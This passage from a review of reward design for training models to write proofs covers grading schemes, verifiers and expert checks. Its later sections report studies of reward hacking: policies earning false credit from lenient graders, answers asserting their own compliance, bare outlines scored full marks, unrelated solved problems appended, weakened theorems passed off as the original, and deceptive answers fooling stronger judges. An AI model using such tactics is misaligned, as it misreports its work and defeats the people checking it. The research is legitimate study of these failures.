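Qu and colleagues report no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so we cannot tell from these figures how much partial credit contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its proofs. After imitation training, it often repeated itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of attempts ran past the length limit, but attempts became shorter as this training continued. An all-or-nothing reward could also have taught the model to finish, since an unfinished proof cannot get full marks.

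Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training schemes and graded both proof tests, so the policy may have learned to write proofs that score well with that model in particular. For its training problems, the team also copied the method used to produce ProofBench's schemes. This could help explain why reinforcement learning improved the ProofBench score so much more than the IMO-ProofBench score, although the problems in the two sets also differ. The 10-point rise on IMO-AnswerBench is good evidence that the policy also learned mathematics that is useful for more than getting high marks from a proof grader.

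### What a human reader found in the proofs

An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs to look for reward hacking. The published notes cover 14 problems, including all six from the 2025 IMO. The evaluator found no clear evidence that the policy was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro and agreed with Gemini's scores on most problems.

The largest disagreement was over a geometry proof for IMO Problem 2, written by a version of QED-Nano that works in repeated rounds. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7, and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof was a very long calculation with algebraic errors, and it skipped major steps by calling them straightforward. It also used the letter D for both a point and a constant, then confused the constant with its square. The team did not consider this deliberate reward hacking because other models often tried similar calculations.

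The smaller disagreements show a more regular problem with undeserved credit. Of the 14 proofs that QED-Nano wrote in a single attempt, the evaluator gave seven a score of 0, and in five of those cases objected to credit that came from the automated grader or its scheme. For Problem 6, which concerns tiles on a grid, the scheme offered a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which the evaluator considered far too trivial to earn anything. For Problem 1, the grader followed its scheme correctly, but the scheme gave credit to a solution with a wrong answer and no worthwhile progress. The scheme was at fault in both cases, but on Problem 4 the evaluator blamed the grader for being too lenient about serious errors.

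The check was not fully independent either, because the evaluator accepted the automated grader's judgement on one long coordinate proof instead of verifying every calculation. The check also covered Gemini 3 Pro, not GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the rewards during training. If the policy had learned to exploit its grader, the clearest sign would be a growing gap between GPT-OSS-20B's scores and human scores on the policy's own proofs, but the team did not report that comparison.

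## Grading proofs when no reference solution exists

A reference solution gives a grader a correct argument to compare an attempt with, which makes errors easier to spot. It also shows which intermediate results lead to a solution, so a grading scheme can give points for reaching them. On an unsolved problem, the grader has to find errors without that comparison, and nobody knows which intermediate results are useful.

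Suppose one attempt at the polynomial problem completes the pigeonhole step and another proves that zero is not a root of P. A careful grader could confirm both proofs. The scheme gives two points for the pigeonhole step and none for the other result because its writer knew how the solution ends. Without that knowledge, a grader would have to solve most of the problem to tell which result deserves credit.

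Training can make a grader better at finding errors, but it is much less clear how to train one to predict which results will be useful on an unsolved problem. Most graders that work without a reference solution therefore measure how close a text is to a complete, rigorous proof rather than how much progress an unfinished attempt has made.

### One scale for every problem

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a full training method of this kind, published by DeepSeek in November 2025. It produced the large model whose proofs Qu and colleagues later used to train QED-Nano. Instead of a scheme for each problem, it has one general scale:

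| Score | What the proof contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A complete and rigorous argument with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | A fatal error, a severe omission or no real answer to the problem |

A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can score 1 only if it also proves that result. A half-finished proof scores 0, the same score Moshkov and colleagues' verifier gives it.

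To train a verifier to use this scale, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample. The verifier then read each problem and proof, listed the faults it found and gave a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier's reward was

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier receives a reward of 0.5 for giving a worthless proof 0.5, and no reward for giving it 1. Choosing the middle score when uncertain doesn't usually increase the expected reward. If a verifier assigns a proof a 70% chance of deserving 1 and a 30% chance of deserving 0, its expected reward is 0.7 for answering 1 and only 0.5 for answering 0.5.

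### Checking that the reported errors exist

This reward has a loophole. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score and invent the flaws it lists, and it still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with what they call meta-verification. Experts scored a set of the verifier's written assessments, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a second checker on these judgements and multiplied its score, R_meta, into the verifier's reward:

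R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The verifier now earns no reward for the right score if the second checker rejects its reasons. The average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second checker measured this improvement after the verifier had been trained to satisfy it, so the true gain may be smaller.

### Rewarding an honest account of a failed proof

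The verifier then supplied the reward for the policy that writes proofs. Early on, the policy tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. The researchers therefore required the policy to write an assessment after each proof, with a score on the same scale, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the score the policy gives its own proof is close to the verifier's and the second checker finds the written assessment sound. The table shows the highest reward a policy can get in several cases.

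| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If all sixteen attempts in a group fail, their rewards can still differ, because an attempt that admits its faults earns up to 0.24 and one that claims success earns nothing. GRPO can learn from these differences, but they reinforce honesty about failure. A page of nonsense can earn the same 0.24 as an attempt that lacks one lemma.

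This reward avoids one bad incentive of partial credit. A policy that solves a problem with probability p and always judges its own work correctly earns 0.24 + 0.76p on average, while one that gives up at once and reports the failure earns 0.24, so trying is better for any p above zero.

### Labelling harder proofs without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks:

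1. The verifier assesses each new proof many times.
2. For every assessment that reports a fault, the second checker gives several opinions on whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed assessments agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

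Repetition helps because a single reading can easily miss a subtle error. If each reading has a 10% chance of finding the error, eight independent readings will all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with an error that every reading would miss. The researchers used only automatic labels in the last two rounds of training and report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

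For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of 64 proofs with 64 assessments each. It repeatedly revised the proofs with the highest average scores and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks. If a proof's true score is 0, its average mostly measures how hard the fatal error is to spot, so it isn't partial credit even though it can take many values between 0 and 1. A partial proof with an obvious gap scores lower than a false proof with a subtle mistake.

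Experts graded the best proofs from this search. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These were excellent results for late 2025, though other systems have since earned full marks at the 2026 IMO. The results show that a policy can learn from a verifier without a reference solution, but the middle score's contribution is unclear because no experiment compared the three-score scale with right-or-wrong scoring.

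Later verifiers check research papers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that a verifier working without a formal proof checker found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. A nontrivial mistake can be repairable, so this result does not mean that all eleven theorems are false.

### Rejecting a proof on one objection

Checking each of 64 proofs 64 times takes 4,096 assessments before any revision begins. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, looked for a way to find errors with less computation. They reject a proof as soon as any one of several readings turns up a flaw.

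A majority vote works badly here because most readings may miss the same flaw. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw and a 5% chance of producing a false objection to a correct proof. If readings are independent, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of five readings | 16% | 0.1% |
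| Any one of five readings | 83% | 23% |

Huang and colleagues also found that majority voting across readings hardly improved a real verifier, while rejecting a proof if the verifier objected in any reading kept improving results as they added readings. Their best version of the second method reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 readings, and an obvious error takes only one.

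They tested this version with GPT-5-mini on the 1,000 expert-graded proofs in IMO-GradingBench, counting a proof as correct only if it had full marks. GPT-5-mini accepted 85% of the correct proofs, down from 92%, and rejected 82% of the flawed ones, up from about 66%.

The researchers then read a sample of the rejected proofs that the test listed as correct. Of GPT-5's 20 objections, nine identified critical errors that the original graders had missed, nine concerned minor faults, and two were nonsense. Of the 20 objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. The rule therefore works only if the reader's objections are usually valid, because one bad objection is enough to discard a good proof.

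Dividing the proof also helped a model revise its own work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs after repeated full readings, and 22 with the version that divides the proof. Most of the gain came from Problem 3, where the score rose from 0 to 7. The score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4.

### Training a checker on right-or-wrong labels

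ProofVerifier, earlier called Proof-RM, is a family of models that judge whether a proof is correct. To train them, Yang, Wang and colleagues (*ProofVerifier*, 2026) assembled 20,904 examples from official solutions, student work and proofs by several models. For most of the model-written proofs, they collected five judgements from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed.

People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. The researchers discarded a combination if too many of its labels were wrong. They accepted 18 of the 30 combinations, in which the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling every proof by hand.

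Requiring all five judgements to agree makes the labels more reliable, but probably removes many of the borderline proofs where partial credit would matter most. The grading of student work was just as strict, since a proof counted as wrong if either of two teachers gave it less than full marks.

The checker writes a long assessment and is rewarded if its final verdict matches the label. A random guess is right about half the time, so training can easily reinforce bad reasoning that happened to reach the right verdict. The researchers had another model look for repetition, broken text and abrupt conclusions, and withheld the reward when it found them. They also adjusted how much long and short assessments count in training, because one standard method pushed the checker towards almost empty assessments and another towards endless ones.

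The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4% of a human-labelled test set, up from 72.5% before training. Its accuracy on ProofBench rose from 56.9% to 69.4%. The smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, correctly judged 76.8% of the test set, but its results by type of error imply that it accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs, which is far too many to use it as a training reward when correct proofs are rare.

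### Why strict checkers give up partial credit

Pessimistic verification and ProofVerifier both put a genuine partial proof in the same class as nonsense. One reason is that people can agree more easily on whether a proof has a flaw than on how many points to deduct for it. Huang and colleagues chose to look for errors instead of imitating human scores because they consider scoring partly subjective.

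The other reason is safety. A scheme based on a reference solution can tie each middle score to a specific result, but otherwise the score depends on the grader's impression of the attempt. Graders with neither a reference nor a scheme give weak proofs the most undeserved credit. A lenient checker that rewards false proofs trains the policy to write more of them, while a strict checker that rejects a correct proof loses one success, which matters when successes are rare.

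This approach is safer, but a group of attempts with no finished proof again produces no training signal. Strict checkers therefore suit problems that the policy sometimes solves, and they are also useful for choosing a final answer from many candidates.

### How First Proof judged research answers

The First Proof exercise, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, changed its grading twice in 2026. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had already solved them, so reference solutions existed. But the referees rated each answer much as they would a journal submission, instead of adding up points for checkpoints.

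*First Proof* (2026) notes that the first batch of problems, in February, had no formal grading scheme. Participants ran their own systems and discussed the answers informally. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems and thought at least five were likely correct, but specialists found an error in one that the company had been confident about.

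Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a stricter procedure. The organisers ran four systems themselves and gave the 39 answers to thirty specialists. Two or three of them read each answer without knowing which system wrote it. The answer then received one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements concern style |
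| Minor revisions | A few errors that the writer could readily correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable |

The top two ratings counted as a pass. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. On two more, the best answer needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

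A rating of "major revisions" gives partial credit without a list of checkpoints. The referee has to judge whether the approach could work if repaired. For an unfamiliar argument, this means predicting how mathematics that nobody has done yet would turn out, which requires an expert in the field. Some referees asked the editors where the boundaries between the ratings lay. Press counts of the best system's successes also varied. Castelvecchi reported six, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported "six or seven".

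The referees often found answers that worked out the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. Under an additive scheme with points for routine steps, such answers could earn a respectable score. A referee who instead asks whether the strategy can be saved looks first at the missing step.

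For the third batch, in October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A blank answer scored zero, as did a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

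If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, submitting an answer raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems and received passing grades on three. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several companies' models, received passing grades on nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received them on seven.

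The third batch and DeepSeekMath-V2 both rank a correct proof highest, an admitted failure second and a false claim of success last. Each gives all admitted failures the same score, no matter how much of the problem the attempt solved.

Thirty specialists can judge a few dozen answers, but not the many thousands that a training run produces. Their reports can still be used to test automatic graders, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built such a test from the second-batch reports. The test excludes one system whose proofs contained many errors and includes only answers on which the referees agreed, so it provides little evidence about how graders perform on answers that experts find hard to grade.

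### What a correct partial result is worth

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result settles half of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. The other half is to prove the "mass gap", meaning that the theory's excitations cannot have arbitrarily small positive energy.

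A committee of five physicists examined a Lean proof supplied by OpenAI. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced. To answer it, the committee had to compare the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas and colleagues described in an earlier statement.

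OpenAI first offered a formal theorem as a test, but the theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. If the committee had relied on the Lean check alone, it would have given credit for more than the first theorem showed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction was based on, which Lean cannot detect.

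So Lean, together with people who check the statement, can establish that a partial result is correct, but not how much progress it represents. Calling the existence proof "half" of the prize problem reflects the number of parts in the question, not their difficulty. The Lean proof would be equally valid whether a grading scheme gave existence 10, 50 or 90 points out of 100.

Mathematicians know that existence comes first here, because the theory has to exist before anyone can prove that it has a mass gap. But they do not yet know whether this construction will help prove the mass gap or whether that proof will need a different one.

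OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, shows how much a proof's correctness and value can differ. In September 2026 the company used about 230,000 lines of Lean to prove that solutions can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The prize problem concerns the equations without such a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the version with a force as probably much easier and less interesting, and says people also disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

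*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%, or about 100 problems. A special case may contain the main idea of a full solution, or it may avoid the main difficulty entirely. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet run the necessary tests systematically on this release.

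A trainer could use Lean to deny credit to false partial results, provided that someone checks the statements. But Lean would accept an easy lemma as readily as a breakthrough, so rewarding every proved statement would favour easy lemmas. Sometimes a later solution shows how much an earlier result contributed. In November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, though he has not released its numerical part. Mathematicians can compare such a proof with the earlier one for the equations with a force, and see whether the earlier proof was a step towards it. But a trainer has to assign rewards long before anyone can make that comparison.

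## How trained models exploit partial credit

An attacker can find flaws in a grading scheme by reading it, but a policy in training is not shown the scheme and finds flaws only by writing answers that happen to score well. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how false credit from grader errors and from scheme flaws builds up while a policy trains on medical and science questions.

### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

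The researchers trained their main policy, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times with GRPO, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (weak or strong). Each question had its own list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned. The training sets contained about 12,500 questions in medicine and 19,800 in science. The researchers also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only on medicine with the weak grader.

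The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers under the same criteria but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of judgements in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of its mistakes gave answers too much credit. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of judgements in both subjects.

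The panel is an imperfect reference. On answers that human experts had graded, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80. The panel is therefore a better grader than GPT-4o-mini, but not clearly better than GPT-OSS-120B.

### How much of the new credit is false

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it at the previous test. The exploitation rate is then

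weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader newly accepts three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, but only two reject the third. Only the second counts as false credit, because rejection must be unanimous, so the rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. Under a majority rule, the third would also count and the rate would be 50%. The rate covers only credit the policy has gained since the last test, so false credit it already had is not counted again.

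| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies exploited the weak grader as much as the smaller one did. In medicine, the false share of new credit for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, even though the panel scored their answers higher than the smaller model's.

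A rate of 65% does not mean that training made the policy worse overall. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average score for the policy rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench, an outside test that uses criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak grader's own scores kept rising to the end, so they did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

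The rates under the strong grader are harder to interpret because a grader makes some mistakes even when no policy is exploiting them. These mistakes are concentrated among newly credited criteria, since a grader may accept a borderline answer in one test after rejecting a similar one in the previous test. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rates as remaining hacking, but a flat rate could come largely from such mistakes. The rise under the weak grader is better evidence of exploitation than the level of any single rate.

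### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of false credit. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of the grader's mistake, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main kinds. The shares below come from medical and science answers, but the examples are invented and use the scheme for the polynomial problem.

| What the grader did | Share | Invented proof example |
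|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The scheme gives a point for reducing the problem to n = k + 1 and setting up the argument. The attempt sets up the argument without the reduction and gets the point. |
| Treated something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The attempt remarks that two zero coefficients in a row are impossible here. The grader assumes that the writer knows why and gives both points for the lemma. |
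| Accepted the right topic instead of the required claim | 29.4% | The attempt proves that a polynomial of degree 3 or more with real, different roots cannot have all its inner coefficients equal to zero. This is much weaker than the lemma, but the grader gives the lemma's points. |

The weak grader gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently produced more of the answers that graders already misjudged, rather than finding new ways to earn false credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a closely related failure on other medical tasks, where graders gave high scores for a criterion when the answer lacked the required information or action.

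The instructions to GPT-5.4 probably influenced these categories. They required the model to name the requirement that the grader failed to enforce, without mentioning the content of the answer. That favours explanations about missing parts over those about false statements. In ProofBench, by contrast, some of the worst over-crediting went to proofs that had every expected part but a false central claim.

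### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Put the criteria in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of these answers while it can see the criteria.
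3. Repeat the calculation for the same answers with the criteria removed.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The "self-internalization gap" is the average without the criteria minus the average with them. If the averages are −1.2 without the criteria and −0.8 with them, the gap is −0.4. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the criteria as it would if it could see them.

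Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores. With the weak grader, the gap narrowed until midway through training, then levelled off or widened while the training reward kept climbing. With the strong grader, it kept narrowing until the end. Longer answers do not explain this, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped narrowing.

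The method requires a policy that can write good answers when it sees the criteria. In medicine, the policy could do this even before training, when the panel gave such answers an average of 0.75. Its answers without the criteria never averaged above 0.38 in the weak-grader run. The gap therefore measured the distance to a good target. On a very hard proof, the policy may fail even when it sees the grading scheme, because knowing that a lemma is worth two points does not show how to prove it. The gap could then close only because the policy had learned to imitate its own bad proofs.

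### Better scores for worse answers

A grader that applies the criteria correctly can still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it could see the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it could not.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the criteria.

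| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, probably because about 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

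The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As they met more of the "contains something" criteria, they made more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with the number of these criteria they met, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from saying more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced criteria.

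The comparison without criteria was also not entirely neutral, because the panel had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This must have helped the original model, whose answers were shorter. Even so, all three panel members found that factual correctness had fallen, which is more serious than a loss of conciseness.

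Training with the strong grader instead of the weak one also reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. However, the strong grader could not apply penalties that the criteria left out. Each combination had only one training run, so the exact differences could change in a repeat experiment.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

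A policy can also earn credit by stating that its answer meets the requirements. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small model to imitate answers by a larger one, which had seen the criteria and been told to score as highly as possible. The small model then went through reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria. The grader gave it full marks. A policy prepared differently wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

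After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers. The researchers then had the same grader, Qwen3-32B, mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the passage that met each criterion about content. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. An automatic check of the quotations accounted for only 0.02 of this drop, and the new instructions accounted for the rest. The grader could evidently detect the missing content but had not checked for it under the original instructions.

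Under the original grading, all eight attempts received full marks in 41.2% of groups. GRPO learns nothing from the scores in such a group, just as it learns nothing when every attempt gets zero. Partial credit is supposed to spread the scores out, but here exploitation had pushed many of them to the maximum.

In another run, the larger model wrote its answers without the instruction to maximise the score. The policy then found a different shortcut and wrote outlines. For a question about why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss performance, but did neither, and got 30 points out of 30. By the end of this run, regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

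The search flagged only 1.7% of answers from the policy with the different preparation, in which the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Regrading barely changed that policy's average score. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the first policy may have picked up its claims of compliance from the answers it imitated, and that reinforcement learning then made those claims more common. What a policy imitates before reinforcement learning could therefore affect which weakness of the grader it exploits.

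### Planting a bias and watching it spread

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to say when exploitation begins or what caused it, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer and a grader may have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias themselves. In their training environment, CHERRL, one grader scores each answer under the criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

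Qwen3-4B was trained on health questions and instruction-following tasks, with four different features. The table gives the training step at which the bonus and the feature had both become clearly more common.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
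| A particular layout | 301 | Not exploited |

The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, and doing so hurt its performance. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The policy exploited features earlier if they tended to accompany good answers at the start. For each feature, Wang, Hao and colleagues divided its odds of appearing in a successful answer by its odds of appearing in an unsuccessful one. This ratio was 1.02 for blessings in health answers, which the policy exploited from step 68, and 0.53 for self-praise in instruction following, which it did not exploit until step 478. Their explanation is that training makes a feature more common when it happens to occur in answers that deserve their scores. The pattern rests on six runs, but it could plausibly occur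 with proofs too. Section headings and the names of relevant theorems often accompany good proofs, so a policy could quickly exploit a grader that overvalued them.

Reading answers from one training step at a time is a poor way to notice such changes. Two automatic monitors that did this each missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early answers with later ones detected all six, usually close to the step where exploitation began.

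### Why hard problems are more exposed

A flaw in the grader matters only if the policy sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines exposure as how often the policy writes a worthless type of answer multiplied by how often the grader accepts it. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a type that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 false rewards per step, while a type that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy is therefore likely to exploit the first type sooner, even though the grader accepts the second more often.

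The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and all-or-nothing rewards. Worthless answers, such as a single bracket, were too rare for the policy to exploit naturally, so they first trained it to write some. The policy then exploited them in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first type to spread was the one with the highest exposure.

All 12 cases involved hard problems, where a false reward is often the only reward in its group and so gets a large advantage. A point wrongly awarded to a proof probably carries the same risk when every other attempt scores zero.

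### From medical answers to proofs

Models have exploited credit for intermediate steps in mathematics. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model earned part of its reward from scores for individual steps and learned to write more steps. With another version of the reward, it attempted the problem, failed, and then appended a different problem that it had already solved. The grader gave the whole text full marks. *H²R* (2026) found that 34.2% of incorrect solutions could get high scores for their reasoning if the reward did not also depend on the final answer.

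In proofs, models can also prove a different statement from the one they were given, a shortcut with no close parallel in medicine. *QED* (2026), which describes a multi-agent proof-writing system and not the QED-Nano model, reports that models sometimes weakened the conclusion, added an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof can be correct. Formal proofs remove many opportunities for false credit, but the model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) still exploited gaps in the code that checked its Lean proofs until the researchers closed them.

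The flaw that Mahmoud and colleagues found in grading schemes may be less severe in a proof scheme with zero-credit items, deductions and caps. But many generated schemes give points for merely stating a lemma, and these have the same weakness as the medical criteria.

Grader error could be worse for proofs. A medical answer with one false sentence may still contain useful advice, but one false step in a proof can invalidate every later step that depends on it. The grader therefore has to check that the steps are true, not just that they are present. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, the model that graded QED-Nano's training proofs, and it agreed with their panel on more than 90% of judgements in both subjects. However, its scores for proofs differed from human scores by an average of more than one point out of seven. A grader that is strong on medical criteria may therefore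 be weak on proofs, and the runs with GPT-4o-mini may better indicate what happens when such a grader supplies the reward for proofs.

A panel of models is also a less reliable reference for proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested ordinary model graders on 21 proofs and found that they repeatedly accepted invalid ones that looked rigorous but had no mathematical substance. A policy can also learn to fool a reference that plays no direct part in its training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general requests, using small graders that had learned from a stronger model. Some of the policies learned to give deceptive answers that earned high scores from the stronger model too.

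Direct evidence from proofs is more reassuring, but there is little of it. Qu and colleagues' human check found no clear hacking but did not cover the grader used in training. To measure an exploitation rate for proofs, experts would have to read attempts from successive stages of training and judge each checkpoint that the training grader had newly credited.

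## Remedies tried in training

Using a stronger grader removed most of the false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but it costs more and cannot correct a grading scheme that rewards the wrong things. Other researchers have kept the same grader and changed the scheme, or how its points add up to a reward. Almost all tested these changes on medical advice, writing, law or science questions rather than proofs.

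### Points that rest on a false step

Suppose each term of a sequence of positive whole numbers depends only on the term before it, and the problem is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. A grading scheme gives 3 points for proving that the terms never exceed some bound, 2 for deducing that some value occurs twice, and 2 for concluding that the sequence repeats from then on. An attempt relies on a false lemma, that no term exceeds 100, but correctly deduces the other two conclusions from it.

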